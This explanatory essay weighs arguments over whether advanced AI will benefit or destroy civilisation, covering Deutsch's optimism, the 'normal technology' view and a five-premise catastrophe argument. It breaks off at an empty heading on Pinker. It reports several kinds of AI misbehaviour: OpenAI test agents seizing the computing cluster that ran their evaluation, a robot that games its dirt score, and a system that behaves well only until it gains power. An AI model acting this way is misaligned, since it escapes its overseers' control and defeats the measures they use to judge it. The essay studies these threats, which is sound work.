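# Whether advanced AI will benefit humanity or end its civilisation: the positions and their premises

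## The question, its terms and the four positions

Artificial intelligence (AI) may soon do most mental work better than people do. Computer scientists, philosophers, economists and the heads of AI companies have long disagreed about whether that would greatly improve human life or end human civilisation. Many of them expect AI to become very capable but disagree about what would happen next. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, argues that the growth of knowledge protects people from disaster, so slowing it down is itself dangerous.

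### Forecast and policy

People usually argue at the same time about what will happen and whether AI development should continue at full speed, but the answer to the first question doesn't determine the answer to the second. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely can still want a slowdown, because even a small chance of losing everything may justify some delay. Others can oppose a pause even if they think disaster is likely, because they expect only the careful developers to stop.

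Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is an example of someone who is hopeful about where AI could lead but worried about its current course. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a November 2026 post in which he wrote that he strongly believes a good future with superintelligence is possible, and that reaching it probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

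Forecasts also depend on assumptions about policy. Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and until this year led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes for better odds than that, and he advises that developers should probably slow down now. An estimate without such a condition includes a guess about what governments and companies will do, so someone who expects a worldwide ban might report a low risk even if they think the technology is lethal.

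### What "ending civilisation" covers

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) found that nearly all scholars count human extinction as an existential catastrophe. Most definitions also include a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and some include the global collapse of civilisation. For this dispute, the useful definition is the broad one, which covers extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of prospects, including permanent loss of control over humanity's own future. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because the loss of prospects would not be permanent.

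Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, draw finer distinctions between four outcomes: extinction; near-extinction, where the population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; loss of autonomy, where people can no longer make meaningful choices; and loss of control, where AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Their estimates of the probability of doom exclude loss of control alone, so someone who shares their expectations but counts it as doom will report a higher number.

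Christiano gives different probabilities for different outcomes. In a 2023 podcast covered by TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, he put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10–20%, and the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at close to 50%. These estimates are compatible because takeover is only one way things could go badly wrong. Irving's 50% and Christiano's near-50% also refer to different outcomes. Irving is talking about everyone dying, and Christiano about machines taking power, which people might survive. Time frames differ too. Cappelen and colleagues ask about the next few thousand years, whereas most public estimates extend no further than this century.

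### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, doesn't qualify because it could only play chess. A being that had ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster would qualify, in an example Cappelen and colleagues take from Bostrom. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) needs only to match humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Deutsch uses that term more narrowly, for a program that can create new explanations, so a system could pass every professional exam and still not be an AGI in his sense.

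*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. If AI does the research that improves AI, each gain may speed up the next, and the takeoff becomes an *intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects an extremely fast transformation. In 2023, Christiano described his own view as a little less extreme, with change that keeps accelerating.

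*Alignment* means that an AI's goals and conduct are those its makers, or humanity, intend. Vold and Harris borrow a textbook example of misalignment in which a cleaning robot is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot's best strategy is to dump the dirt and pick it up again. The definition also leaves open whose intentions count when the makers and humanity want different things. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, point out that most technical work has dealt with one person instructing one machine.

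The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It becomes superintelligent and turns the world, including people, into paperclips. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) works through this example in detail. If the thesis is right, a machine could behave this way without being stupid or broken.

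*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. On this view, "it is wrong to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips" would stay true even if every mind left in the universe disagreed. Some people hope that such truths would restrain a superintelligence. Häggström argues that their existence wouldn't be enough. The machine would also need *access to moral truth*, meaning that a sufficiently capable reasoner can learn what the truths are. (He calls this moral cognitivism, a term philosophers normally use for something else.) And it would have to act on what it learned. *Moral internalism* says that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is thereby motivated, at least somewhat, not to do it. The hope requires a stronger form in which that motive wins.

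### The argument for catastrophe

People who expect catastrophe word their argument in different ways, but most versions need five premises:

1. Someone builds superintelligence.
2. It arrives too fast, or is too powerful, for people to correct their errors.
3. Intelligence does not itself bring good goals.
4. Training does not reliably supply them.
5. A superintelligence without good goals would displace humans.

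The last premise usually rests on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A machine that makes paperclips needs metal and energy, as would machines with nearly any other goal. Critics such as the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun object that the argument attributes human motives to machines. Vold and Harris reply that the argument doesn't require machines to be malicious or even conscious. They cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans and it succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

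Published versions of the argument tend to be shorter. The one Häggström defends, as formulated by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, has two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. This version obscures a disagreement over how often real training would produce a superintelligence with terrible goals. The orthogonality premise implies only that a superintelligence *could* have such goals. Vold and Harris rebuild the argument step by step and conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence, a risk they rate as very low. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes a far stronger claim, that smarter-than-human AI developed this decade will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe". Getting from "possible" to "by default" depends mostly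 on the second and fourth premises of the longer version.

The first premise may also be stronger than the conclusion requires. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level AIs controlling weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and argue that competition between these AIs and humans could end in destruction without any superintelligence.

### Which premise the optimists deny

Optimists reject different steps of the argument. The forum post *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* groups them by the step they reject, and most of its groups match the five premises fairly well.

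Some deny that superintelligence is coming. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that making language models bigger will produce AGI. Cappelen and colleagues answer that this kind of doubt applies more to the next few decades than to the next few thousand years. That seems right, because the failure of one method only postpones the problem unless some barrier would stop every later method too.

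There are two different objections to the second premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to find and fix what goes wrong. Deutsch's objection rests on *universality*, the thesis that any mind able to create explanations can in principle understand whatever any other mind can. Russell compares humanity's prospects under superintelligence with those of gorillas, whose future depends on what people allow them. If Deutsch is right, the comparison fails because humans, unlike gorillas, can create explanations.

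Those who reject the third premise think that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know better. Vold and Harris quote the writer Michael Chorost's response to Bostrom's scenario of an AI that covers the Earth with solar panels. Chorost says that by the time an AI can imagine doing this, "it'll know that it would be morally wrong". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes a similar claim, and the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of a superintelligence that pursues a narrow goal regardless of the consequences is close to self-refuting.

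Others accept all this but deny the fourth premise, because they expect engineers to solve the problem. They may expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research, or trust training in which one AI gives another feedback based on written principles. Some people doubt the fifth premise because they think that most goals would leave people unharmed, or that a superintelligence would leave Earth. A small group accepts every premise but denies that the outcome would be bad.

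A person can be less worried than MIRI without rejecting any of the five premises. Suppose they give each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is still alarming. Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive: science stalls, the world bans the research, the machines' goals turn out harmless, or people detect and disable the dangerous machines. Any one of these is enough, but to call the risk negligible, an optimist must be very confident in at least one of them, or fairly confident in several that don't fail together. The five-premise calculation leaves out other dangers, such as terrorists using AI or a war between states racing to build it. Cappelen and colleagues do count misuse by terrorists, and name it and a misaligned AI acting on its own as the two most salient routes to destruction.

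According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any scholarly publications had systematically developed the case against existential risk, and much of that case appeared in opinion pieces and interviews. Weak statements of an optimistic view are therefore easy to find, but they aren't good evidence that the view itself is weak.

### The four positions

Deutsch is the leading defender of the view that knowledge is the remedy. He argues that problems will always arise, that people can solve them, and that a society that slows discovery is less prepared for the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI is an ordinary technology that, like electricity, can transform society and still remain under society's control. Yudkowsky and MIRI hold that catastrophe is the default outcome and that only halting the race for superintelligence would prevent it. Bostrom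 is the best-known source of the view that the outcome depends on the order and pace at which technologies are developed, and of the policy of *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

This last position is the least uniform. It includes both Christiano's call to slow down and the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who use models of economic growth to argue that faster progress can sometimes lower the total risk. All three believe that the second and fourth premises are not yet settled, and that what people do in the meantime will help decide whether they come true.

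### Where the ideas came from

Vold and Harris trace the fear of advanced machines to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines that might one day hold supremacy over the world. Alan Turing gave the fear its modern form in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The statistician I. J. Good explained how a fast takeoff could happen, an idea that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces to a 1959 paper. In the better-known version, Good (1966) observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. He wrote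 that it would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Bostrom formalised the orthogonality thesis in 2012 and brought the pessimistic arguments together in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. The optimistic position comes from the philosophy of science of Karl Popper, who argued that knowledge grows as people guess and then eliminate their errors. Deutsch extended this into the claim that people can achieve anything the laws of nature permit, given the right knowledge.

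### AI at the end of 2026

The leading systems in late November 2026 were weeks old. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from three American companies within ten days, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Abilities remain uneven. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (2026) reports that a system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture in quantum computing that had stood since 2008. OpenAI says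 that of 322 laboratory-made proteins with shapes designed by GPT-6.2, 35 attached to their targets (Linford, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, 2026). An Anthropic mathematician believes that he and Claude have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but the proof was still unverified when Common Dreams reported this. Earlier in the year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

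## The case that problems are soluble and more knowledge is the remedy

David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks people can solve any problem whose solution the laws of physics allow, though he doesn't think they are bound to. He made this argument at greatest length in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a book about knowledge in general, and has since applied it to AI in interviews and public conversations.

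### How the argument runs

The argument begins with Popper's view that knowledge grows by guessing and correcting errors. On this view, nobody receives knowledge ready-made from the senses or a teacher. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch applies this even to learning a language. The learner has to guess what other people mean from their behaviour alone, so everyone ends up with a slightly different version of the language. He most values guesses that are explanations, meaning accounts of what is really there and why it behaves as it does.

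According to the book, any physical change that someone might want, such as curing a disease or deflecting an asteroid, is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Suppose there were a third kind of change, one that no law forbids but that no amount of knowledge could achieve. That permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Regularities have explanations, and the explanation of this one would either be a law of nature or follow from one. A law would then forbid the change after all, so the third kind cannot exist.

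Deutsch derives from this what he calls the principle of optimism, that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. If people die of a disease and no law of physics requires them to, they lack the knowledge to cure it. But he says in Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that the world will never be perfect, even after people have eliminated everything they now think of as a problem. Steven Pinker often cites Deutsch's motto that problems are inevitable, problems are solvable, and solutions create new problems. He repeated it in 2023 in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*.

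On this view, nobody knows what the next serious problem will be, so the best preparation is a general ability to create knowledge quickly. A society that slows discovery to protect itself from one technology also delays solutions to its other problems, including dangers it hasn't noticed yet. Deutsch told Sana that he sees no danger to civilisation at present, but that slowing down is a catastrophe.

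### Soluble does not mean solved in time

An asteroid that will hit the Earth in thirty years is a soluble problem. The same asteroid a month away is probably fatal, even though the laws of physics are the same, because nobody has worked out how to build the necessary rocket that quickly. The principle of optimism guarantees that a solution exists, but humanity survives only if someone finds it in time.

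Deutsch accepts this. He told Sana that there is no limit to the size of the errors people can make, and that every creative society before the Enlightenment destroyed itself by impeding its own ability to solve problems. He expects that in a million years people will either have spread through the galaxy or, almost certainly, be extinct. When Patel asked him in *David Deutsch* (2022) about the slowdown in research over the past fifty years, Deutsch answered that there are no guarantees and that decline could start tomorrow. So his optimism isn't a forecast that AI will go well, and someone could accept every step of the argument so far and still expect AI to kill everyone.

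The claim that faster discovery makes people safer therefore needs another premise, that new knowledge helps protectors at least as much as destroyers. Patel put to Deutsch an objection he had heard from the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks destruction costs far less than building and asks what will happen when a new bomb costs $60,000. (Bostrom makes a similar point when he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a fatal one.) Deutsch addressed a version of this objection in his conversation with Walker. The first nuclear and biological weapons needed the resources of rich states. Because Enlightenment countries hold nuclear weapons, he argued, others have little to gain by attacking them, which gives them decades to deal with hostile states. But he agreed that such weapons get cheaper, and said "we're doomed" unless someone eventually works out how to spread the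 Enlightenment to bad actors.

Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose. It does much less against a small group with a cheap weapon, and nothing against an accident. Cowen's objection seems to me the most serious one to this part of the case, and Deutsch's historical example doesn't resolve it.

Deutsch (2015), in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment*, argued in a debate with the astrophysicist Martin Rees that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge. Rees was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about politics, and he warned of catastrophic risks. People can know how to prevent a disaster and still fail to agree on doing it. Deutsch could reply that knowing how to run institutions is also knowledge. That reply is consistent, but it makes "lack of knowledge" cover every possible cause of failure, so the call for more knowledge doesn't help a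 government decide whether to pay for faster chips or better treaties.

Deutsch concedes more about halting dangerous research than his talk of catastrophe suggests. Patel asked him about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Deutsch said that people always have to decide which knowledge to discover first, which he called a problem of scheduling. He agreed that it would be reasonable in principle to stop the experiments until the laboratories were secure, though he distrusts blanket stops. By the same reasoning, an AI company could reasonably hold back a more capable system until it knew how to contain it.

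Deutsch's main objection to a moratorium is practical. He told Walker that bad actors won't obey one if disobedience brings a military advantage. Pinker answered that a society can also decline to spend a fortune on a dangerous technology, and wondered whether anyone would have built the atomic bomb without the war against the Nazis. Deutsch thought such restraint would only have delayed the bomb by a fixed amount. But a fixed delay is very valuable if people use it to find the protective knowledge first, and Deutsch himself says that the order of discovery matters.

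### Prophecy and the probability of doom

Deutsch also denies that anyone can know how likely doom is. *The Beginning of Infinity* distinguishes *prediction*, which follows from a good explanation, from *prophecy*, which is claiming to know what nobody can know yet. Astronomers can predict the state of the Sun a billion years from now because nothing in the Sun creates knowledge, but the future of humanity depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. Anyone who could describe next century's discoveries in detail would already have made them. In the dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch gives the example that nobody in 1900 who tried to list the knowledge needed to generate electricity in 2000 would have included the properties of the uranium atom.

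He is harshly critical of "p(doom)", a person's subjective probability that AI will cause human extinction. He argues that answering zero or one amounts to declaring that no evidence could change your mind. Anyone who gives a number in between has already lost the argument, because even one in a million sounds too high for the end of the human race, and if the loss is infinite then any precaution is justified. He also objects that the number describes only what someone believes, and he would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular kind of machine.

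The complaint about infinite losses works only against people who treat the loss as infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, which would justify substantial spending on safety but not stopping AI regardless of the consequences. The figure grows if future generations count, so the complaint has some force against people who include them. It has little force against Irving's 50%, because a probability that high is worrying even if the loss is finite.

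Pinker defended putting numbers on predictions as a form of mental discipline. He cited Philip Tetlock's research, in which people who did this and adjusted their numbers in response to news regularly beat pundits with big ideas. He also conceded that a number may be little better than random when people are spectacularly ignorant, and that AI doom could be such a case. Forecasters can estimate the risk of terrorism from the number of attacks in the past five years, but they have no comparable record of superintelligences.

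Deutsch is probably right that these estimates carry little information. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on precautions, and whatever it decides will imply some view of the danger. Unpredictability also counts against confident hope, because if nobody can foresee discoveries, nobody can foresee that the knowledge needed to control a dangerous AI will arrive before the AI does. Deutsch told Walker his guess was that AGI was still a very long way off, but on his own theory people can't foresee the date of such a discovery.

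### Do present systems create knowledge?

Deutsch is enthusiastic about current AI. He told Sana that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, let him write perhaps twice as fast, and that he hopes they will go further. But he doesn't think they are going towards AGI in his sense, because they don't create explanations. In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch and Siskin make the stronger claim that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that an AI, as a computer program, is the opposite of an AGI. A good AI does what its users want, whereas a creative mind such as an AGI may decide that they asked the wrong question.

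This is why he finds AI safety a rather boring subject. The public argues about how safe driverless cars should be, and engineers then build them to that standard. He compares research on AGI safety to research on starship safety, since nobody knows what technology an AGI or a starship would use.

Impressive behaviour doesn't change Deutsch's mind, because he thinks much of it can be produced without explanations. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another cat do so. Deutsch replied that a cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for producing useful behaviour in new surroundings, so the cat can jump on the handle without a theory of handles. He told Sana that mental arithmetic is similarly mindless because it is a game with a fixed objective, whereas a gardener works out what the garden should be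 while tending it.

The results of 2026 seriously challenge this view. An Anthropic system proved the old conjecture in quantum computing without a published proof to copy. Deutsch could reply that people had posed the conjecture and that the rules of mathematics determine whether a proof works, much as the rules of chess determine who wins. The proteins that GPT-6.2 helped design could also be tested clearly, since each one either attached to its target or didn't.

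But this reply also applies to a lot of human research, since mathematicians spend much of their time on problems that somebody else posed. Andrew Wiles didn't invent Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody thinks his proof was mindless. If finding a hard proof takes the creativity Deutsch has in mind, then an AI system has shown some of it. If it doesn't, then much of what people admire in human research doesn't take it either, and the line between AI and AGI matters less than he supposes. A stricter test would be whether a system can come up with a new problem or concept that changes what researchers work on, as Deutsch did with quantum computation. A proof of an old conjecture and a batch of proteins don't show whether one can.

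When Sana asked him what a sign of AGI would look like, he said it would be a theory, in a book or a paper, that explained what general intelligence is, and not anything in the machine. This is awkward for a follower of Popper, because nothing a machine did could then count against his view. The assumption that a theory must come first is also doubtful. Evolution produced human creativity without a theory of it, and AI training likewise selects programs by their results, whether or not the engineers can explain how those programs work.

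The danger also does not depend on whether AI can create explanations, because the AI agents that took over OpenAI's computing cluster earlier in the year did so whether or not they had that ability. The comparison with driverless cars assumes that engineers can build a system to meet an agreed standard, which is disputed for the most capable systems.

### Could an AGI be beyond human understanding?

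Deutsch thinks an AGI, in his sense of the term, could not be as far above humans as humans are above ants, though many people fear it would be. He explained his reasons most fully to Patel.

The first half concerns hardware. Alan Turing described a universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A human brain can do the same, since a person can work through any program's steps with pencil and paper. Hardware therefore limits thought only in speed and memory, and technology can increase both.

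The second half concerns ideas. Rees thinks extraterrestrials may comprehend things that people can't, however much hardware people add to their brains, just as apes can't comprehend quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that any special brain part needed for such ideas would itself be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do its job. He also thinks that anyone who proposes a limit to understanding has to explain why it exists. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable propositions by proving that no method can settle them. Without such an explanation, he told Sana, believing in a realm closed to human minds is like believing that gods live on Mount Olympus.

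The hardware half is sound, but a person can run a program without understanding what it does. For example, Deutsch can work through Grover's algorithm, a method for searching with a quantum computer, line by line and prove that it works, yet he says he has no intuition of why. Universality in his sense also requires that people can always turn steps they can follow into an explanation they can grasp. His argument for that is mostly about who bears the burden of proof, and he acknowledges that no experiment could refute it. It is a reasonable conjecture, but it doesn't justify much confidence about a mind that nobody has encountered.

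Universality also offers less protection than it seems to. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a literacy survey, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, if they acquired the necessary culture and wanted to. Even if he is right, that would take years, and in the meantime people with the same potential differ enormously in what they can do. The Inca could have understood everything the Spanish understood, but the Spanish still conquered them. So universality may refute Russell's comparison with gorillas, but it doesn't refute a comparison with conquered peoples.

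### Speed and numbers

An AGI might also think faster. Deutsch accepts that a pure mathematician who thought ten times as fast would get through ten times as much thinking. But a faster computer won't speed up work that has to wait for data, such as data a satellite needs three years to collect. His main answer is that people can use the same hardware. He told Sana that a fast AGI is simply an AGI with a fast computer, which a human can have too.

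A computer on a desk doesn't speed up the brain of the person using it, though. An AGI could move to a faster machine as soon as somebody built one, while people would need a way to connect their own thinking to it, which is much harder to engineer. Deutsch's principle implies that people could eventually build that connection, but the danger lies in the years before they do.

Deutsch also questioned how much copying an intelligence many times would help. Sana's founder, Joel Hellermark, asked him whether a billion intelligences at Deutsch's level would be a massive advantage for humanity, and Deutsch replied that two might be. He cited the economic law of comparative advantage, arguing that people are valuable because they differ, so an exact clone would add almost nothing and would compete with the original for the same job. He also doubted that AGIs would want to copy themselves, because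 each would be a person who owned the computer it ran on, and a copy would need its own computer.

This is one of the weaker parts of his case. A second, identical surgeon can operate on a second patient, and an army doesn't need every soldier to be different. Copies needn't stay identical either. In the dialogue with Pinker, Deutsch argued that identical twins raised in one home still turn out differently because each creates ideas of their own. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of a creative mind would soon become a thousand different researchers. The point about property relies on law, which would restrain only the AGIs and companies that obeyed it.

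### AGIs as people

Deutsch's most distinctive claim is that an AGI would be a person. He argues that a brain only computes, so a program with the full range of human thought would also have feelings and experiences. Pinker wasn't convinced. He said that a machine might go through all the motions with "no one home", and that subjective experience might depend on the material brains are made of. Deutsch regards this as dualism, the belief that minds involve something beyond the physical process. Pinker thinks the question can't be settled.

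If AGIs are people, then forcing them to work is slavery, and so is shackling their thoughts. Deutsch told Walker that he can see this leading only to a slave revolt, which he considers the most plausible way for AGI to end in doom. He considers the usual safety proposal, to build a mind that can only want what its makers want, both a crime and a cause of the disaster it is meant to prevent.

Pinker asked why such a machine would mind. Following the philosopher David Hume, he holds that what a system wants is separate from how clever it is, so engineers could build one that was content to serve. Pessimists also rely on a similar claim, the orthogonality thesis. Deutsch answered that a machine can't be both creative and obedient. An inventor in 1900 looking for a new source of power had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and sunlight, and choosing takes values. If the inventor could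 never revise those values, the search would eventually reach a dead end.

The example shows only that a creative mind must be able to change its views about how to reach its goals, which is less than Deutsch needs. A medical researcher can abandon every theory she started with and still want to cure the disease. To show that final goals must also be open to revision, Deutsch has to rely on his belief that moral knowledge is objective and grows along with other knowledge.

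The claim that AGIs would be people isn't obviously reassuring, because people are often dangerous. Adams introduces an interview with Deutsch in *What The Bot with Reuben Adams* (February 2026) by saying Deutsch believes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. Deutsch's reason is that open societies have learned to live with creative people. They have what Popper called traditions of criticism, customs such as free debate and elections that let people challenge ideas and rulers without tearing society apart. Deutsch told Walker that, by his estimate, at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. He thinks people could do better with AGIs if they took the problem seriously, changed their laws on education and gave each AGI the means to join society as a member.

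Taken at face value, a rate of one in 100 million means about 80 seriously dangerous people in a world of eight billion. But that rate describes children who grow up slowly among other humans, with one body each and no way to copy themselves. If one bad AGI made a million copies of itself, the rate would not indicate how many dangerous AGIs to expect. Deutsch grants that nobody has a foolproof way to stop a person from becoming immoral, and he wants the new laws in place before the first AGI exists. That plan depends on advance warning, which he expects because he thinks a published theory of general intelligence will come first. If an AGI emerged from training without such a theory, its makers might not know that they had created a person until it was at work.

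## The case that AI is a technology society will control as it did others

Many people who expect AI to go reasonably well base this on the history of railways, electricity and cars rather than on a theory of knowledge like Deutsch's. They expect AI to do some harm, which people will notice and engineers, courts and regulators will deal with. They can believe this without thinking AI is weak. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued that AI may already have reached something like AGI. Yet he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that he ranks extinction by AI with the chance that aliens land tomorrow.

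### The record so far

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists ways people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation, none of which has done so: nuclear war, toxic pollution, exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming. Such fears are fairly recent. When Benjamin Franklin watched the first hot air balloons, he saw that air power would transform war and hoped this would convince rulers that war was foolish. Even in the 1860s the nearest equivalent was a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out. The article suggests that something about modern society may spread these predictions whether or not they are plausible, but grants that each one has its own reasoning and needs its own test.

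The record of failed predictions of catastrophe is weaker evidence than it looks. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to write about it, so any civilisation that checks will find only predictions that failed. This matters less for collapses that would leave survivors, and the absence of those is some evidence for the optimists. People also escaped some of these dangers partly because they responded with arms control treaties, new crops and pollution laws, so their survival doesn't show that such precautions were unnecessary.

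An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that governments have handled earlier technologies well, from the printing press and aviation to recombinant DNA. It claims that the most successful approaches combined mandatory standards with procedures that kept costs down for industry. It also suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and comparing how plausible the two sound, since an AI that could design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine. But a virus can spread before anyone has manufactured the vaccine, so Cowen's worry that destruction is easier than protection applies here.

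The most familiar precedent is economic. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes an argument he used to accept, that machines have taken over 99% of the jobs people did in 1790 and there is no mass unemployment. He has since become extremely concerned about AI. In the past, machines took over particular tasks while people moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. An AGI, by definition, would leave few or no mental tasks of that kind, so the pattern could break even if it has held for two centuries.

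### Why invention is faster than change

The most careful version of this case is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think its effects will unfold over decades and people can stay in control without drastic measures.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates *methods*, *applications* and *diffusion*. A method is a technique, such as a better way to train a language model. An application is a product that uses the method. Diffusion is the spread of that product as people and organisations adopt it and change how they work. A laboratory can improve its methods in months, but diffusion limits how fast the economy changes.

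Electricity shows how slowly industry can adapt to a new technology. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, because their machines still stood around a central drive shaft. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. That took about forty years, because it required new buildings, new skills and new ways to organise labour.

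AI is adopted even more slowly where mistakes can kill people. Epic, which makes health-record software, sold hospitals a tool meant to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests, but independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so doctors had already spotted some of the cases it seemed to predict. After such an experience, hospitals test the next tool more carefully.

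Building applications can be slow too. A developer of driverless cars learns about rare failures only by driving many miles, and can't safely drive those miles until the car is fairly good. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever an AI has to learn from the real world and its errors have serious consequences.

They also distinguish intelligence from power. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. They regard AI as one more such tool, and expect that as it takes over routine work, more human jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it.

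The argument from diffusion is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence against harm from a system that no one has adopted yet. OpenAI's agents took over a computing cluster during testing, when they had no customers. AI may also spread faster than electric motors did, because the computers and networks are already in place. A system that could do a whole job would require less reorganisation than a tool that did part of one, and it could help with the reorganisation that was still needed.

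In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the dispute in a joint statement with several of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until something like a strong AGI existed, and that a strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be normal. Much of the case therefore depends on a forecast that such systems won't arrive soon. An analogy with electricity can't settle whether they will, because it describes how people adopt an invention and gives little evidence about what laboratories will invent.

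### Resilience or prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, the policy of restricting the most capable AI to a few well-guarded organisations, much as governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. People who fear superintelligence may favour it, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is hard to enforce when know-how spreads and costs fall. They also argue that it concentrates power in a few companies, so that one theft or failure affects everybody. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they add, the world will have accepted intrusive controls to guard against a threat that did not exist.

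They prefer *resilience*, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments can fund software security and defences against pandemics, require companies to report incidents, and protect whistleblowers. These measures help whether or not superintelligence is near. Some are already under way. Zvi notes in *AI #196* that the United States now has a national policy for screening orders of synthetic genetic material.

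"AI as Normal Technology" puts much weight on defences outside the model because a model can't always tell when it is being misused. An AI asked to write a persuasive email, for example, can't tell whether the user runs an advertising campaign or a fraud. The paper argues that a model that refused every such request would be useless, so it makes more sense to catch the fraud with email filters and bank checks. It also disputes the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the world's resources to do so. A system that took orders that literally, it argues, would fail at small jobs long before anyone let it run a factory.

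That answer assumes that small failures come first and look like the large ones. It wouldn't apply to a system that behaved well only until it gained power. Resilience also requires that some people survive to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that almost any disaster would require several defences to fail in turn, but this is less clearly true when an opponent is looking for gaps in those defences than it is of most industrial accidents.

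### Pinker's four claims

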